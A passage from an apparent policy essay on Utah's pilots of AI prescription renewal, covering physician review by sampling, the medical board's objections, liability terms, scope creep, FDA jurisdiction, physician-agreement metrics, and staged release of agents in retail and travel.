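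August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the pilot covers renewals of about 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones. The AI checks prescription records and screens for interactions, missed supplies and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). At first, a clinician reviews each renewal in advance, and the company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces that oversight.

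### What a monthly sample can catch

Sampling detects a general decline well but often misses rare errors. Suppose an AI issues 3,000 renewals a month and physicians check 10 percent of them. If one renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the AI makes about three such errors a month. The 300 sampled cases will include none of them in about three months out of four.

Sampling can also miss a problem with a single group of drugs. If 60 of the 3,000 renewals are for blood thinners, the sample will include about six. An update that makes the AI get one in ten of these 60 wrong would put about six patients a month at risk, and slightly more than half the time the sample would contain none of their renewals. Checking all 60 would add little work, so a company should review every high-risk renewal, sample the rest, and look at all cases that pharmacists or patients have queried.

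A monthly check may find an error only after the patient has received a 90-day supply of a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the companies running the two new treatment pilots, Nolla and Expect Fitness's pelvic physical therapy, to report a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours. The report triggers a pause and a return to physician review of every case. Doctronic's contract, as signed, has no such automatic step, although the state can end the contract at any time for any reason.

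These rules work only if the company hears about harm. A patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company whose app renewed her prescription. The third phase of Doctronic's contract includes customer surveys, but these measure satisfaction. The company should also ask every patient after a month whether she has seen a doctor, stopped taking the drug or gone to hospital.

### The medical board's objections

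On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses need adjusting and new interactions appear. Patients who keep refilling without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians wrote in its own letter that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a condition is getting worse.

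The state replied the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the AI performs a full assessment each time. It also invited the board to look at the pilot's data and future proposals.

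The reply is a fair answer for phase one, subject to the limits of physician review. It doesn't settle whether the AI should later renew prescriptions alone, which was the main objection of the board and the college. The board's argument also has a gap, because the board compares the AI with a careful reassessment, while in ordinary practice a covering doctor often approves a queue of refills with little individual review, as the state pointed out in a later memorandum. Neither side had figures on how often such refills go wrong.

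The board has since gained influence. It now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state, and a physician it chose oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. One member, Bill Hamilton, told FOX 13 that the working group isn't a blanket approval of AI pilots.

### Renewing a drug without the patient's record

Doctronic sees which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed but may not see the patient's medical record. Suppose a doctor told a patient last month to stop a blood pressure tablet because her kidneys were failing, and she misunderstood. The pharmacy's records may still show an active prescription, and she will tell the AI that nothing has changed.

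In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options. The first would require Doctronic to obtain the record or arrange a free video visit before renewing anything. The second would require it to recommend one of these and document the reason if the patient declined. The third would leave the terms unchanged. The office preferred the second, partly because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule might shut many of them out. It also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give emergency refills without seeing a full record.

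The memorandum acknowledges the weakness of that comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her, and past test results matter most in long-term illness. But the memorandum's main safety argument contradicts itself. It says that records would add little because Doctronic's list leaves out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but then proposes that patients taking blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone should have current blood tests on file.

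For drugs like these, a strict requirement seems better. The state could let patients without a record renew an antihistamine but require a record or a video visit for a blood thinner. The office's proposals would partly do this. Before each blood-thinner renewal, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and any planned procedure, and would pass the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any question. That rule would send the Monday caller's case to a physician if the scan includes a biopsy. The office also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and Doctronic's list no longer includes it or the headache drug butalbital.

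### Liability, scope creep and outside evaluators

The Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello raised two further concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). One was that the contract leaves it unclear how far Doctronic is accountable when an error injures a patient. The other was scope creep, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes as a company significantly changing a tool after approval without the scrutiny it got at the start.

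Her first concern was justified. The contract preserves a patient's right to sue, but in May the office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry insurance or insure themselves.

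It is not entirely clear what standards apply to the doctor whose name appears on the prescription. According to the FAQ, the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are unchanged. But in Doctronic's contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. An injured patient can still sue, but the state has given up one of its usual ways of making that doctor careful.

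There are also early signs of scope creep. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many escalations too cautious. According to the state's data sheet, the office welcomes overcaution and isn't rushing to reduce it. If Doctronic lowers the threshold, the AI will approve cases it used to escalate, and the 91 percent figure won't apply to them. Those cases should go through prior review from the start, and so should injectable drugs, which Pavelle hopes to add.

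Outside evaluators could help to police such changes. In October 2026, the state announced a network of evaluators that includes Vega Health, the Coalition for Health AI and a Stanford research centre. They will assess a product's expected benefit, how it might fail, and what evidence would change the decision to admit it, but the state will make the final decision. The office has also begun an independent review of Doctronic's figures. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* lists an advisory group that includes staff from Vega Health and the Coalition for Health AI, as well as Mello, who is at Stanford. The state should make sure that nobody evaluates a pilot they helped to approve.

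### The FDA's position

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, which can include software. When the Doctronic pilot became public, the agency declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A former chief counsel of the agency thought it might defer to the states or later require authorisation.

Utah's agreements can waive only state rules. In November 2026, Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* still advised telehealth companies that FDA device requirements could apply, depending on what a tool does. A company that passes every stage in Utah could therefore still need federal permission, and a clinic should not treat the FDA's silence as a finding that the system is safe.

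### Is agreement with physicians the right measure?

The main advantage of measuring agreement between the AI and doctors is that results come quickly. If one renewal in 1,000 causes serious harm, a sample of 250 patients will probably include no such case, but comparing 250 pairs of decisions can show that the AI often disagrees with doctors. Early stages therefore have to rely on agreement or a similar measure.

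But doctors also disagree with one another. The State of Utah told the medical board that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed among themselves. If each physician is right 91 percent of the time, an AI that is always right would agree with them only 91 percent of the time. Even a good system might then miss Legion's 98 percent mark, unless Legion's cases are easier. A system could also reach that mark because its reviewers approve whatever they see, whether or not the AI is good.

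The reviewers in the Doctronic pilot also judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a planned operation, the physician could easily miss the gap too and agree with the AI. The measure of agreement would be more reliable if the physician decided first, with the patient's record but without the AI's recommendation. A second physician should then review a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements, and both physicians should grade the possible harm, as with medical answers.

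In the later stages, the state should measure what happens to patients, including those who go without a refill. The office's memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. An AI that agrees with doctors slightly less often could do more good overall if it prevents many gaps in treatment. The state could compare missed doses, adverse events and hospital visits between the AI's patients and similar patients who renew in the usual way. Randomly assigning patients to the two groups would be better, because people who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier.

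### Staged release for travel and retail

Airlines and shops can use the same sequence, often more easily. Their past cases usually end in a record that software can check, such as a changed flight or a refund, and most wrong refunds can be corrected. A shop might reasonably let an agent make refunds under $20 without prior review from the first day, up to a daily cap, and use the full sequence for larger refunds and for changes to customers' accounts.

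Each stage should have a minimum duration as well as a minimum number of cases, because a high-volume operator can reach the number before the agent has handled unusual conditions. An airline that handles 5,000 changes a day could get through 1,250 cases in one morning. Staff might then stop checking before the first snowstorm, when thousands of flights are cancelled and a temporary rebooking policy applies. If no storm occurs while staff are still checking, the airline should simulate one.

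Customers also adapt to an agent in ways that patients asking for a statin mostly won't. If word spreads that it refunds missing parcels without asking questions, more customers will falsely report parcels missing. Testing on past cases and running the agent silently can't reveal this, because customers haven't yet had a reason to make those claims. After release, a shop should check repeat claims and sudden rises in one type of refund more heavily than the rest.

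Most shops have no medical board that might object and no state office that must approve the next stage. The manager who decides whether to end prior review may also pay the reviewers out of the department's budget. The company can give that decision to someone outside the department, such as its internal auditor, and let any employee who finds a serious error switch prior review back on.
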